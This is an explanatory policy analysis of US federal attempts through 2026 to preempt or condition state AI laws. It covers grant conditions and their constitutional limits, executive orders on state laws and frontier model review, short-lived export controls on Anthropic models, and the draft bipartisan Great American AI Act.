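Three weeks before the Action Plan came out, Congress refused to restrict state AI laws. The House had passed a ten-year ban on most of them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Senate Republicans tried to make the ban a condition of receiving federal funds before giving up on it. Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) reports that the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The Action Plan then proposed using federal funds in a similar way without new legislation.

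Luna warned that the Constitution limits this, citing *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress had expanded Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and states that refused to take part also risked losing all their existing Medicaid money, which was over 10 percent of an average state's budget. The Supreme Court held that this left states no real choice, and that Congress could withhold only the new money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court had let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, which put less than half of one percent of South Dakota's budget at risk.

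AI funding is much closer to the highway case. The largest sum at stake so far comes from BEAD, a $42 billion federal program for extending broadband. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds*, Missouri could lose $900 million. That one-time sum is about 2 percent of the state's annual budget of roughly $50 billion, so a court would probably not find the threat of losing it coercive based on its size alone.

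States have a better argument, which Luna did not make. *Sebelius* limits Congress's spending power, but the Action Plan left the grant conditions to agencies, which have no spending power of their own. An agency can attach a condition to a grant only if a statute allows it. In 2018 the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled on this ground that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The appeals court in New York allowed some similar conditions in 2020, but only because it read the grant statute as authorizing them.

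The answer therefore depends on the program. If a state prohibits hospitals from using diagnostic AI, for example, an agency has a good reason not to give that state a grant for diagnostic AI. The Action Plan's wording is fairly cautious, because it applies only to discretionary funding and only as far as the law allows.

Trump's order of December 11, 2025 went further. According to Lawfare, it told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible, as far as federal law allows, for BEAD money left over after building networks. The order cites the parts of the BEAD statute on approving states' plans and on how states may use the money. Reading a power over AI laws into those provisions is a stretch, especially since the Senate considered such a condition and dropped it.

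Critics also object to the policy itself. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* argues that the administration attacked state laws long before a durable federal framework existed to replace them. The Center for American Progress, in *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, calls the December order "a legally unjustifiable incursion into the rights of states".

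Luna had answered this kind of criticism in advance. Luna wrote that the Action Plan does not call for preemption, and that under it the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that are "not unduly restrictive to innovation". Luna added that states can keep applying their general laws on fraud, deception and civil rights to AI. The point about general laws is sound. But under the plan, the agencies that hand out the money decide which AI laws are prudent, so a legislature can't know before it votes whether its bill will qualify. In Missouri the fear of losing funds became an argument against an AI bill, so the policy could influence states without any agency having to defend it in court.

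### From the plan to executive orders

Luna predicted that the Action Plan would have limited effect unless Congress acted, and called its measures to protect innovation "unenforceable" without legislation. Events over the next year largely supported this prediction on state laws. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reports that the December order followed another defeat for preemption in Congress. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* stresses, it did not invalidate any of them. By June 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission were late with the steps the order required. The Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI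 against Colorado.

In the American Action Forum's outlook for 2026, Luna listed the December order among Trump's measures to sustain American leadership but did not assess its legality. Luna explained that preemption kept failing because earlier proposals had offered no federal standard to replace the state laws, and expected it to gain support only if Congress linked it to such a standard.

The White House partly adopted this approach on March 20, 2026, when it published a legislative framework with proposals in seven areas. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that the framework explicitly asked Congress to act, which the Action Plan had not done. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had co-sponsored the amendment removing the ban on state laws, had published a rival draft. Alston & Bird found that her draft generally matched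 the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability, and would repeal Section 230.

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which responds to the dangers of the most advanced models by asking developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Trump had backed out of signing a similar draft on May 21 over worries about American competitiveness. Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, and the final order expressly rejects mandatory licensing.

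The America First Policy Institute, which is generally friendly to Trump, warns that under the review, developers may not have to disclose powerful models they have trained but not released. Biden's order required companies to report on their training whether or not they planned to release the model.

On June 12, ten days after the administration signed an order based on cooperation, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, barring foreigners from using them. Anthropic shut off access for everyone to avoid accidentally breaking the rules. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30 and calls the administration's approach "volatile".

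In this episode, Luna's prediction held only in part. Like Biden with the Defense Production Act, the administration applied an older law to AI, and it could take two of the world's most advanced models off the market without asking Congress. But it had difficulty making policy that companies could predict. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* draws this lesson, describing the restrictions as "ad hoc" and arguing that without a clear statute, neither governments nor developers know how to handle advanced models. It does not mention the June 2 order or the March framework.

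### The draft Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It comes close to what Luna had said preemption would need. For three years, states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop frontier models. In exchange, large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on their testing and notify regulators of serious safety incidents. Licensed private auditors would check whether the plans were adequate and whether developers followed them. Developers would not need the government's permission to release a model.

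The draft would also establish CAISI in law. The center would remain part of NIST, write voluntary standards and evaluate American and foreign models. It would receive $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. At present, a Commerce secretary could rename the center again or close it. AAF is not quite right to trace the center to a 2023 executive order, but it is right that policy that depends on executive action can change with each election.

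AAF described the draft as an attempt at a middle ground and did not endorse or oppose it. It mainly questioned the line between developing a model, which only the federal government would regulate, and deploying it, which states could still regulate. For example, a hospital company might further train a frontier model to decide which patients need urgent care. If a state required tests for dangerous errors, the company could argue that the rule regulates development, while the state could argue that it regulates medical use. AAF pointed out that most consumer products are built on frontier models in similar ways, so the question would come up often.

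AAF also asked whether transparency and audits are enough when risks are hard to foresee, and whether Congress should also address children's safety, privacy and intellectual property. It wrote that federal policies that had been flexible enough for the early years of chatbots "are proving insufficient" for frontier models. This is a noticeable change from July 2025, when Luna mainly worried that early rules would stifle innovation.

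The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Congress has passed a narrower law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. AAF recommends this kind of targeted safeguard. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that Congress has enacted the Great American AI Act or any other general framework for AI. Any bill it has not passed by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.
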